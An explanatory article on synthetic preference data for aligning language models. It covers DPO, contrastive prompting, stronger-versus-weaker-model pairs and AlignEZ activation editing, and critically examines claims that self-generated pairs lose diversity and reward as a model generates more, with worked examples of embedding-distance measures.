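# Diminishing returns from synthetic preference data: how diversity and quality change as a model generates more

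## What is synthetic preference data, and in what ways can one make more of it?

Synthetic preference data is training data for language models, made up of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) and two answers, one labelled as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). Developers train a model on these pairs late in its development, once it can already follow instructions, to align it, which means bringing its behaviour closer to what people want. The data is synthetic when the prompts, answers or labels come from a model instead of people, and self-generated when that model is the one being trained.

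Synthetic preference data is attractive because it costs less than human comparisons, which take time and pay. Even a machine judge costs money. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having OpenAI's GPT-4o score the answers behind one open dataset of 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000. A model that writes and labels its own pairs can keep producing them for as long as there is hardware to run it, and *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) refers to an "unlimited amount" of new data. Whether the later pairs are as useful as the earlier ones depends a good deal on what "more" means.

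*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of a synthetic preference pair. The prompt is a conversation in which a user has asked how to ruin someone's reputation and now wants to make an insulting claim about a person. The chosen answer calls this "a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warns that the claim is probably false and could seriously harm the other person's life. The rejected answer begins "By all means, please do", but also says that nothing justifies the claim. LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote both answers, and no person labelled them.

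### From pairs to a trained model

The older way of using such pairs goes through a reward model, a model that gives an answer a score meant to predict human preference. The usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

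Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model.

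Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their method, DPO, rests on a rearrangement. For any reward $r$, the language model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

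$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the starting point) and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, both answers in a pair share the prompt, and so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model, with parameters $\theta$, and its reference copy:

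$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each pair, the formula takes how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and rewards the model for making the difference large. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model, with a larger value allowing less movement. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If the chosen answer then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626. Each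 term of the average compares two answers to one prompt, and no term compares one pair with another, so the formula by itself does not reward variety.

DPO remains in regular use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, applies it after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Several of the projects below use a similar method, SimPO, which takes the same pairs as input but drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

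### Making pairs without people

Another way to make preference pairs is to prompt a model for a better answer and a worse one. In RLCD, Yang and colleagues give one model two versions of each prompt, identical except that a short description calls the assistant harmless in one and harmful in the other. The answer to the harmless version is labeled as the chosen one without any scoring. They argue that this reduces noise, because two answers to the same prompt are often so similar in quality that a model's preference between them is close to random. For the conversation about ruining a reputation, the rival method of sampling twice from one prompt produced two answers that both went along with the user, yet the scoring model preferred one of them by 0.58 to 0.42.

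Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs, used it for reinforcement learning, and had people compare the resulting model with one trained by the rival method. When a 7-billion-parameter model had written the data, the raters favoured RLCD on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 4.71 against 4.29, and on helpfulness it nearly disappeared (4.51 against 4.49). Presumably a stronger model is also better at scoring answers, which leaves less for the contrasting prompts to correct. Labels assigned by construction can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the instruction or happen to sample a poor response, so that the "good" answer is the worse one. It therefore adds a score that the model computes for its own answers.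 AlignEZ, the method of *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), also starts from pairs that a model writes for itself, but uses them to edit the model's internal representations.

A more common method is to sample several answers to each prompt and rank them. UltraFeedback, a dataset used in much of this literature, has four scored answers per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its standard version, in which the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one. The answers can come from several sources. *Tulu 3* (2024) collects them from open and proprietary models of various sizes and families, and for some prompts pairs an answer from the model being trained with one from another model. The ranking can come from a reward model, a large model acting as judge, or the model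 being trained. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, use the last of these. They first train a model on 2,000 human-labelled pairs, then calculate its preference between two new answers from the probability ratios in the DPO formula. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, use no human data at this stage. Their model writes the prompt and both answers, and is then prompted to say which answer is better.

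Preference pairs can be made without a judge by taking the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. Geng and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version for every rejected one. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it agreed with this rule in 80.5% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, against 63.0 for the same model trained on the far more expensive Tülu 3 data. *Olmo 3* adopted the method for its reasoning model, using 200,000 prompts, with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It reports that training the model to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, while training it to prefer those answers to much poorer ones made it better.

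A fixed pair of writers has a weakness, however, and a larger dataset does not cure it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider any feature of style, such as bullet points, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the weaker model's. Someone who looks at that feature alone, and guesses when it does not discriminate, will identify the chosen answer with probability

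$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from bullet points alone is right three times in four. This shortcut is as reliable in a million pairs as in a thousand. In experiments on mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models, where chance is 50%, and separated them perfectly for another. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score by 4.80 points, while training on data written by a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14.

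The original data differed in having many writers and a judge. To separate these two factors, Curci and colleagues also built pairs from nine models without a judge. This data beat the single-pair average for three of the four models they trained, but fell well short of the judged data. Their finding is hard to reconcile with that of Geng and colleagues, who trained different models on different prompts. It is not settled which of these differences explains the disagreement.

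### Four ways of making more

A developer who wants a larger dataset, or wants to use more computation to build it, can add distinct prompts, sample more answers per prompt, form more pairs per prompt, or run more rounds. Papers often report only the number of pairs, which conceals large differences in how the datasets were built.

New prompts widen the range of situations that the data covers, as long as they differ from the existing ones. Yin and colleagues give their model a different persona for each prompt, and their default dataset has 60,000 samples. Dong and colleagues train the model to turn three keywords from a random paragraph of web text into a user's request, and make 50,000 prompts this way in every round.

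Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't necessarily enlarge the dataset. One baseline that Dong and colleagues test samples five answers per prompt, keeps the best and the worst as a pair, and discards the other three. Compared with sampling two answers, this takes two and a half times as much generation and yields the same number of pairs, but each pair is chosen from more candidates.

Forming more pairs per prompt adds pairs without necessarily adding text. From $k$ answers one can form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for four answers and ten for five. With four answers per prompt, UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts would yield up to 383,802 pairs, although the standard version keeps only one pair per prompt. Each answer would appear in three of the six pairs, so the sixfold increase would add no answers beyond the four already generated for each prompt.

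A round is one cycle of generating pairs with the current model and training it on them. Kim and colleagues run three rounds, on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts that do not overlap, and each round's answers come from the model that the previous round produced. Adding rounds therefore changes the model that writes the answers as well as the amount of data. Dong and colleagues run four rounds, but each time they retrain the initial model on the accumulated pairs. Their rejected answers always come from that initial model, and their chosen answers are rewritten versions of what the latest model produced.

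The table gives five hypothetical datasets, each of exactly 10,000 pairs.

| How the 10,000 pairs arise | Distinct prompts | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to each prompt | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Five answers to each prompt, best and worst kept | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 prompts, each used 100 times with two fresh answers | 100 | 20,000 |
| 100 prompts with 15 answers each, 100 of the 105 possible pairs kept | 100 | 1,500 |
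| Four rounds with 2,500 new prompts each, two answers per prompt | 10,000 | 20,000, from four successive models |

Adding "more pairs" may not have the same effect in each of these rows. For example, the fourth dataset has as many pairs as the second, but they are built from at most 1,500 different answers, compared with 20,000 in the second.

### Diversity and contrast

Researchers commonly use embeddings to measure how different two texts are. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The distance between two vectors approximates the difference in meaning between the texts. Preference data complicates this because it contains two separate things to measure.

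Diversity is how much the samples in a dataset differ from one another. The usual measure is the average distance between the embeddings of two samples, taken over all pairs. Dong and colleagues use an equivalent measure for prompts. They draw 1,000 prompts from their own data and 1,000 from each of three older datasets, then compute each prompt's similarity to all the others from the same source. Their own prompts are the least similar to one another, and therefore the most diverse.

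Contrast is how much the chosen and rejected answers in a pair differ, in embedding or in reward. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that preference data gives a better learning signal when the two answers contrast, and proposes producing such pairs by having a model revise an answer. Geng and colleagues measured contrast as the gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 21 combinations of models, results after training improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

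A dataset can have high contrast within pairs but low diversity across them, or the reverse. Ten thousand pairs about the same pancake recipe, each with an excellent and a useless answer, have strong contrast and hardly any diversity. Ten thousand unrelated questions, each with two nearly identical answers, have high diversity but little contrast. A fall in "distance" as a dataset grows is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured between the two answers in a pair or between different pairs.

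A large distance within a pair also does not guarantee that the answers differ in the respect that matters. In the data that Curci and colleagues built from Qwen 3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of pairs, so some of the contrast was in length. Yang and colleagues had tried to prevent such unintended differences by wording the good and bad versions of their prompts as similarly as possible, so that the answers would differ in harmlessness and little else.

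## What happened when a model generated more and more of its own preference pairs?

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that as a model generated more preference pairs, the samples became more alike, the answers meant to be good scored lower, and their lead over the answers meant to be bad shrank. They infer that scaling up such data for DPO is "likely counterproductive", and that a small set of pairs is more useful for representation editing, which changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights alone. However, these findings describe the data, and the researchers did not test whether DPO gets worse when it trains on more of it.

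The analysis of growing datasets is a small part of a paper about editing. The method, AlignEZ, appeared in 2024 in a safety-only version, *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?*, and a general version, *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*. *Alignment, Simplified* is the 2025 revision of the general version. The 2024 papers reported that editing closed the gap between base models and their tuned counterparts by an average of 17% in the safety version and 31.6% in the general one.

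### Writing the pairs

AlignEZ starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. For each query, the model completes two unfinished prompts. One tells it that it is a helpful assistant, the other asks it to pretend to be a harmful one, and both end with "Your answer to this query should:". The completions describe traits of a good and a bad answer. The model then answers the query twice, once with each set of traits in the prompt, and the two answers form a preference pair. As in RLCD, the label depends on which prompt produced the answer, but in AlignEZ the model writes the contrasting descriptions itself for each query.

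The words "helpful" and "harmful" change with the task. For writing, the contrast is between a "creative" assistant and a "dull and boring" one. For red-teaming requests, which are designed to provoke harmful output, it is between a "responsible and safety-first" assistant and a "malicious" one.

Adila and colleagues clustered the traits that one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced. Many are sensible, such as explaining the solution in steps for a good mathematics answer and "Give the wrong answer" for a bad one. Others fit poorly, such as a cluster for malicious answers that describes a commitment to protecting animals from harm. Another cluster, for bad mathematics answers, describes phrasing that is hard to distinguish from a correct response. A model that achieved this would produce a bad answer nearly identical to the good one.

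To reduce such noise, AlignEZ drops pairs whose answers are too close together in the model's embedding space. For this step, Adila and colleagues cite earlier research that linked training on very similar pairs to a higher probability of the rejected answers.

### From pairs to directions

For each remaining pair, AlignEZ records the model's activations at the last token of each answer, taken from the output of the feed-forward block in a given layer. It subtracts the activations of the harmful answer from those of the helpful one. With $K$ pairs and activations of $d$ numbers each, the differences form a matrix with $K$ rows and $d$ columns, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors:

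$$H^{\text{help}} - H^{\text{harm}} = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The singular values, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, measure how much of the differences each vector accounts for.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The first direction is then $(1, 0)$, with a singular value of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, and the second is $(0, 1)$, with a singular value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The first direction captures what the pairs share and accounts for 90% of the total squared length, while the second captures how they differ. In a real model, we hope the shared part is helpfulness and the rest is incidental, such as the topic of the query.

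$K$ pairs can supply at most $K$ directions. A pair whose difference repeats an earlier one only adds weight to an existing direction.

When the model answers a new query, AlignEZ goes through the directions $\theta$ one at a time and changes the activation $\hat{x}$ in a layer:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \alpha\, f\big(\langle \hat{x}, \theta \rangle\big)\, \theta$$

The inner product $\langle \hat{x}, \theta \rangle$ measures how far the activation extends along $\theta$. To remove harmful content, $\alpha$ is $-1$ and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so an activation that extends 0.5 along $\theta$ moves to 0, and one at $-0.5$ stays there. To add helpful content, $\alpha$ is 1 and $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent, so an activation at 0.5 moves to about 0.96.

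For each query, AlignEZ removes only the directions that point the same way as the query's activation and adds only those that are perpendicular or opposed to it. It edits the five layers where the activation lies most strongly along the directions, though Adila and colleagues chose the number five arbitrarily.

These formulas don't guarantee that an edit helps. A singular value decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction is helpful, and the additive edit pushes an activation further towards the side it is already on, so $-0.5$ becomes about $-0.96$. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

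### How good were the pairs?

Adila and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for four base models and four kinds of task. Each cell below shows the average normalised reward of the helpful answers, then of the harmful ones, with the helpful answers' win rate in brackets.

| Base model | Mathematics and coding | Reasoning | Writing | Red-teaming |
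|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.384 / 0.321 (69.9%) | 0.582 / 0.501 (59.9%) | 0.420 / 0.401 (56.2%) | 0.298 / 0.268 (55.8%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.512 / 0.412 (70.5%) | 0.445 / 0.412 (57.1%) | 0.467 / 0.423 (56.4%) | 0.298 / 0.268 (46.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.579 / 0.458 (62.0%) | 0.838 / 0.645 (58.8%) | 0.732 / 0.540 (63.0%) | 0.402 / 0.241 (71.8%) |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.360 / 0.339 (53.4%) | 0.441 / 0.372 (64.4%) | 0.505 / 0.463 (55.2%) | 0.600 / 0.382 (73.6%) |

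The helpful answers have the higher average in all sixteen cells, so the labels carry information. They are much less reliable for individual pairs, though. The sixteen win rates average 60.9%, so the reward model's scores contradicted roughly two labels in five. Agreement was higher for Geng and colleagues' labels, at 80.5%, although the judge and the models were different.

The paper's text reports win rates above 55% throughout, but the full table shows 53.4% for Mistral-Nemo on mathematics and coding and 46.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on red-teaming. In the second case, the helpful answers lost more often than they won but had the higher average reward, which can happen if they won by larger margins than they lost by. However, both average rewards for that model on red-teaming match those of the 1-billion-parameter model to three decimal places. That looks more like a copying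 error than a coincidence and makes the red-teaming figures for both small models hard to rely on.

Several other cells have win rates close to chance. If each was based on 300 pairs, the number of examples the paper mentions when describing its steering baselines, the standard error would be about three percentage points, and a win rate of 55.2% would be hard to distinguish from 50%.

The average gap and the win rate measure different things. On reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's answers have an average gap of 0.193, one of the largest in the table, yet the helpful answer won only 58.8% of the time. On mathematics, the smallest model has a gap of 0.063 and a win rate of 69.9%. DPO's loss uses the labels but not the reward scores, so a correct label counts the same whether the chosen answer is slightly or vastly better, and an incorrect one trains the model toward the worse answer. (Very similar answers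 cause a separate problem in gradient training.) A shrinking average gap therefore doesn't show how many more labels are wrong.

In the first version of the paper, Adila and colleagues instead assessed the data by training a simple classifier to tell helpful from harmful answers by their embeddings, then testing it on unseen answers. Editing generally helped more where the classifier did better, most clearly for the Mistral model, though two of the Llama results did not fit this pattern. So the benefit of editing, too, seems to depend on the quality of the pairs.

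### What changed as the data grew

When Adila and colleagues then increased the number of self-generated samples, the average pairwise distance between embeddings, the reward of the helpful samples, and the reward gap between helpful and harmful samples all declined. Since the gap narrowed while the helpful samples got worse, the reward of the harmful samples must have fallen less, stayed the same or risen. The paper plots these results as curves without printed values, so they show the direction of the changes but not their size.

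The paper's text does not give the sample counts. A decline that starts after fifty pairs would be a serious obstacle to training on such data, but one that starts after fifty thousand would hardly matter to most projects.

It is also unclear whether the extra samples came from new queries or from further answers to the same ones. The paper's notation has one pair per query, but Adila describes several responses to each query in a post on the laboratory's website, also titled *Alignment, Simplified*. Twenty answers to one question about the price of some books will resemble each other, so adding them can lower the average distance even if the model answers new questions with as much variety as before. A decline across new queries would be stronger evidence that the model was repeating itself.

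The embedding model is also unknown. The paper names one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only for clustering the traits, and it filters similar pairs using the base model's own activations. Two texts can be close in one of these spaces and further apart in the other. The paper also doesn't report how much the curves vary between runs. This matters most at the left-hand end, where an average over a few samples can easily be high or low by chance.

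The fall in reward is in some ways more puzzling than the fall in distance. If a model draws each answer independently, from the same mix of queries and with the same prompts, the expected reward is the same for the thousandth answer as for the first, so a larger sample should make the average more precise without lowering it. A real decline would mean that something else changed, for example that the later queries were harder or that the model had started to list weaker traits. The apparent decline could also be due to chance, if the first samples happened to be good ones. Without the sample counts and some measure of variation, a reader cannot choose between these explanations.

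### The case for few pairs and editing

Adila and colleagues use this decline to argue for generating only a few samples. If further samples are worse and more repetitive, a developer gains little by generating thousands of them to train on. Their editing results are meant to show that a method can work with so few.

GPT-4 compared the edited models' answers with those of the unedited base models on mathematics and coding, reasoning, writing, and red-teaming. The net win is the percentage of answers judged better than the base model's minus the percentage judged worse. For Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics and coding, 41.0% were judged better and 38.4% worse, a net win of 2.6 points. The net win averaged 7.2 points across all sixteen combinations of model and task, and was positive in fourteen.

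The paper compared AlignEZ with two older editing methods, inference-time intervention (ITI) and contrastive activation addition (CAA). Both computed their edits from hh-rlhf, a dataset of preference pairs that the paper treats as ground truth. AlignEZ improved models more consistently than either method, as ITI had a positive net win in 75% of the combinations and CAA in 56.3%. It did not improve them more on average, since CAA's sixteen results averaged 7.4 points. Matching CAA is still a respectable result, because AlignEZ used only the model's own pairs.

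At least two of the four examples the paper prints to show that editing helped are questionable. In one, the correct total for five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45 is \$280, but the base model answered \$250 and the edited model answered \$380. Another asks how many brothers David has if he has three sisters with one brother each. The answer is none, but the base model said three and the edited model said there was not enough information to decide. The red-teaming example is more convincing. When asked for a Twitter thread proving that global warming is a hoax, the base model wrote one, while the edited model declined and cited the scientific consensus.

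The paper also has a theoretical analysis, which assumes that activations are sums of independent concepts and simplifies the edit to a single layer. Let $\gamma^2$ be the squared strength of a helpful concept in its direction and $N$ the combined variance of the noise in that direction. An edit then multiplies the concept's weight in the activation by an expected factor of at least

$$1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + N}$$

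The factor is 2 with no noise, 1.5 when the noise equals the signal, and 1.1 when the noise is nine times the signal, so noisy pairs also weaken editing. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so the theory does not predict whether a small set gives better directions than a large one.

Adila and colleagues trained models with DPO on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and all of UltraFeedback, then applied AlignEZ, an editing method. They reported that the model trained on 1% of the data, with AlignEZ, performed on par with the one trained on 25%. With one pair per prompt, that is roughly 600 pairs compared with 16,000.

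### The DPO experiment that is missing

This comparison is good evidence that editing can help when preference data is scarce, but it doesn't test training on self-generated data. The DPO models were trained on UltraFeedback, which the paper treats as ground truth, and only the edits used self-generated pairs. A control would have continued DPO on the model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, using the same self-generated pairs as AlignEZ. Adila and colleagues report neither this control nor any DPO run on self-generated sets of increasing size.

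Adila and colleagues' experiments with UltraFeedback show, if anything, that DPO gains from more data when the pairs are good. In the first version of the paper, editing added less benefit when the DPO model was trained on a larger share of the dataset. They had expected this, because DPO itself helps more as training data grows. The only basis for inferring that more data would do harm is therefore the declining quality and diversity of the self-generated samples.

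That decline supports a claim of diminishing returns, in the usual sense that each addition helps less than the one before, but it doesn't show that the added pairs were counterproductive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 100 pairs have an average reward gap of 0.10 and that the average over 1,000 pairs is 0.07. The 900 added pairs then have an average gap of about 0.067, so their helpful answers still lead by two thirds as much as those in the first 100. The added pairs would be counterproductive only if a model trained on all 1,000 ended up worse than one trained on the first 100.

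That inference is a reasonable hypothesis. If the labels of the later pairs were no better than chance, the pairs would add only noise and training compute. If the later pairs repeated a few mistakes, training on them could make the model learn those mistakes thoroughly. About two in five labels are already in doubt, so they could not get much worse before they stopped being useful. The hypothesis could be tested by training the same base model with DPO on increasingly large sets of self-generated pairs, each containing the smaller ones, and running AlignEZ on the same sets. Repeating this with sets that grow through new queries and with sets that grow through more answers to old queries would show which kind of growth causes the problem.

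### Later work

No independent replication of the growing-data analysis seems to have appeared by October 2026. The laboratory's post from early 2025 does not discuss the analysis and describes the code for AlignEZ as "coming soon".

One chapter of Adila's doctoral dissertation, *Representation-Centric Approaches to Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026), covers the same study and adds a comparison with direct prompting, in which the model receives its own list of traits as an instruction, without any editing of its activations. Prompting consistently made the answers worse, while editing improved them. A base model seems to benefit more from the contrast between its good and bad answers than from a description of a good one, which supports the idea that even noisy pairs contain a usable signal. The dissertation also extends the approach to personalisation, under the name Chameleon.

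Other researchers have kept generating pairs to train on. *Icon2* (2025) extracts directions in a model's activations that represent human preferences. It uses them to filter instructions the model has written, and then to steer the model as it writes, so that the two answers to each instruction differ clearly. *Icon2* edits activations to produce better training pairs, whereas Adila and colleagues present editing as a replacement for training. Yin and colleagues report that preference optimisation on their fully self-generated data improved their model's results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat ability, without weakening it at question answering or mathematics. Training on purely self-generated pairs can therefore work, at least with their model and their method of generating data.

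## What does average pairwise embedding distance measure, and what makes it fall?

Average pairwise embedding distance measures how different two randomly chosen samples from a dataset are, on average. Adila and colleagues used it to measure diversity, which fell as the amount of self-generated data grew. If samples are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, the expected average is the same for ten samples as for ten thousand, so size alone doesn't lower it. A real fall means that later samples came from a narrower source, or that the samples were not independent, for example because the model answered the same queries again.

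### Calculating the average

A dataset of $n$ samples with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ allows $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons between two samples. (These comparisons are not preference pairs, whose two answers share a prompt.) The measure is the mean distance over all of them:

$$\bar D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(e_i, e_j)$$

The distance $d$ is often cosine distance. For vectors of length one, this is 1 minus the inner product, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones.

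In this case the formula has a much shorter form. Let $m$ be the mean of the $n$ vectors. Their sum is $nm$, and multiplying out its squared length gives

$$n^2 |m|^2 = n + 2\sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

Solving for the average inner product and subtracting it from 1 gives

$$\bar D = 1 - \frac{n^2|m|^2 - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n\,(1 - |m|^2)}{n-1}$$

The average therefore depends only on the number of samples and the length of their mean vector. Vectors that point in many directions largely cancel, which leaves a short mean and a high average distance. Calculating the average from the mean vector also avoids the 49,995,000 comparisons that 10,000 samples would otherwise need.

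The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have pairwise distances of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.533. Their mean vector is $(0.533, 0.6)$, with a squared length of 0.644, so the short form also gives $3 \times 0.356 / 2 = 0.533$. Adding a second copy of $(1, 0)$ adds distances of 0, 1 and 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.5.

Adding a copy of a text can also raise the average. If nine texts are identical and a tenth is at distance 1 from them, the average distance is 0.2, because 9 of the 45 pairs are at distance 1 and the rest are at 0. Adding a copy of the tenth text raises the average to 0.33, because 18 of the 55 pairs are now at distance 1, although the dataset contains nothing new.

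### Why independent samples give a level curve

Let $\delta$ be the expected distance between two independent draws from some source. Every term in the sum compares two such draws, so every term has the expected value $\delta$, and so does their average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar D] = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \delta = \delta$$

The expected average pairwise distance does not depend on the number of samples, even for a model that can produce only three answers and picks one at random each time.

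Unlike average pairwise distance, some other measures fall simply because a dataset grows. If a computer draws random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected distance between two of them is one third, however many it draws. But the expected distance from a number to its nearest neighbour falls from about 0.055 with ten numbers to 0.005 with a hundred, because the same interval becomes more crowded. A fall in average pairwise distance therefore needs an explanation other than the dataset's growth.

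Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* that one model mostly produces homogeneous responses, with similar styles and failure patterns, and they have a pool of ten models compete to write the answers instead. This homogeneity makes the average pairwise distance low from the start, but it doesn't make the distance fall as the model generates more.

Average pairwise embedding distance can fall by chance. Ten samples give 45 distances but only ten independent texts, so one odd text affects nine of the distances. If each point on the curve adds new samples to the previous set, and the first few happen to be unusually varied, their effect fades gradually, which can produce a smooth decline that looks like a trend. Repeating the whole experiment several times would show whether the decline was a trend or chance.

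### Answering the same queries again

Suppose a model answers each of $q$ queries $m$ times. Two answers to the same query are at distance $w$, and answers to different queries are at a larger distance $b$. A share $(m-1)/(qm-1)$ of all comparisons is between answers to the same query, so the average distance is

$$\bar D = b - (b - w)\,\frac{m-1}{qm-1}$$

The table uses $w = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$.

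| Answers per query | 5 queries | 20 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.773 | 0.795 |
| Unlimited | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.794 |

With five queries, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.69 as the dataset grows from five samples to fifty. It falls because the first five samples all answer different queries, and later samples have to repeat those queries. The model has not become more repetitive, since two answers to the same query are as different at the end as at the beginning. With 100 queries, the same tenfold growth lowers the average by less than 0.01.

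More than half of this fall in average distance comes from adding a second answer to each query, and the curve then flattens towards a floor. If the distance keeps falling steadily over many rounds of answers, the fall has some other cause.

The order of generation matters as much as the content. If the model answers the first of the five queries ten times before it moves on to the second, the average is 0.20 after ten samples, 0.52 after twenty and 0.69 after fifty. The curve now rises, even though the fifty texts could be the same as before. In a random order, the expected curve would be level at 0.69, because any two texts would be equally likely to appear among the early samples. A trend in average distance therefore always reflects the order in which samples arrived, and a curve is hard to interpret without a description of that order.

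### Reading the AlignEZ curve

The AlignEZ paper does not specify the order, which distance function the curve uses, or whether the curve is calculated from the helpful and harmful answers together or separately. At least four explanations remain possible.

Average pairwise distance may have fallen because the model answered a small number of queries repeatedly, or because it answered new queries but the later ones were more alike than the earlier ones. The model may also have given more uniform answers to equally varied queries. This explanation would best support the argument against generating more data, but something would have to cause the change, since the model's weights stay fixed while it generates. One possible cause is a prompt that includes earlier output. Finally, the first samples may have been unusually varied by chance.

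A change in the queries could lower both the average distance and the reward of the helpful answers, while reused queries could explain only the drop in distance. For three of its four tasks, AlignEZ takes queries from just-eval-instruct, a collection that merges several older datasets. If the experiment used these queries one dataset at a time, the later ones could be both more uniform and harder. This is conjecture, but a list of the queries in the order used would settle it.

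Computing the average for each new batch alone, rather than over all samples so far, would help to separate the explanations. If each batch contains one more answer to the same five queries, every batch has an average of 0.80, even while the cumulative average falls to 0.69. If the source is getting narrower, later batches have lower averages than earlier ones.

### What the average leaves out

A dataset with only two different texts can count as more diverse than one with 100 when diversity is measured by average pairwise embedding distance. Fifty copies each of two texts that are 0.9 apart have an average distance of about 0.45, while 100 different texts, each 0.4 from all the others, have an average distance of 0.40.

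Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, found the same weakness in real training data. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who developed RLCD.) They built datasets of 10,000 samples for instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each. Datasets with 100 distinct samples, each repeated 100 times, had the same average distance as datasets of 10,000 samples picked at random, 0.634. But the models trained on repeated samples scored −1.35, while those trained on random samples scored 1.20, where each score is the sum of results on two chat benchmarks, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

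The repetition barely lowers the average because only 99 of the 9,999 comparisons involving a given sample, about 1%, are with its own copies. The other 99% are with different samples, and those distances are the same as they would be in a varied dataset.

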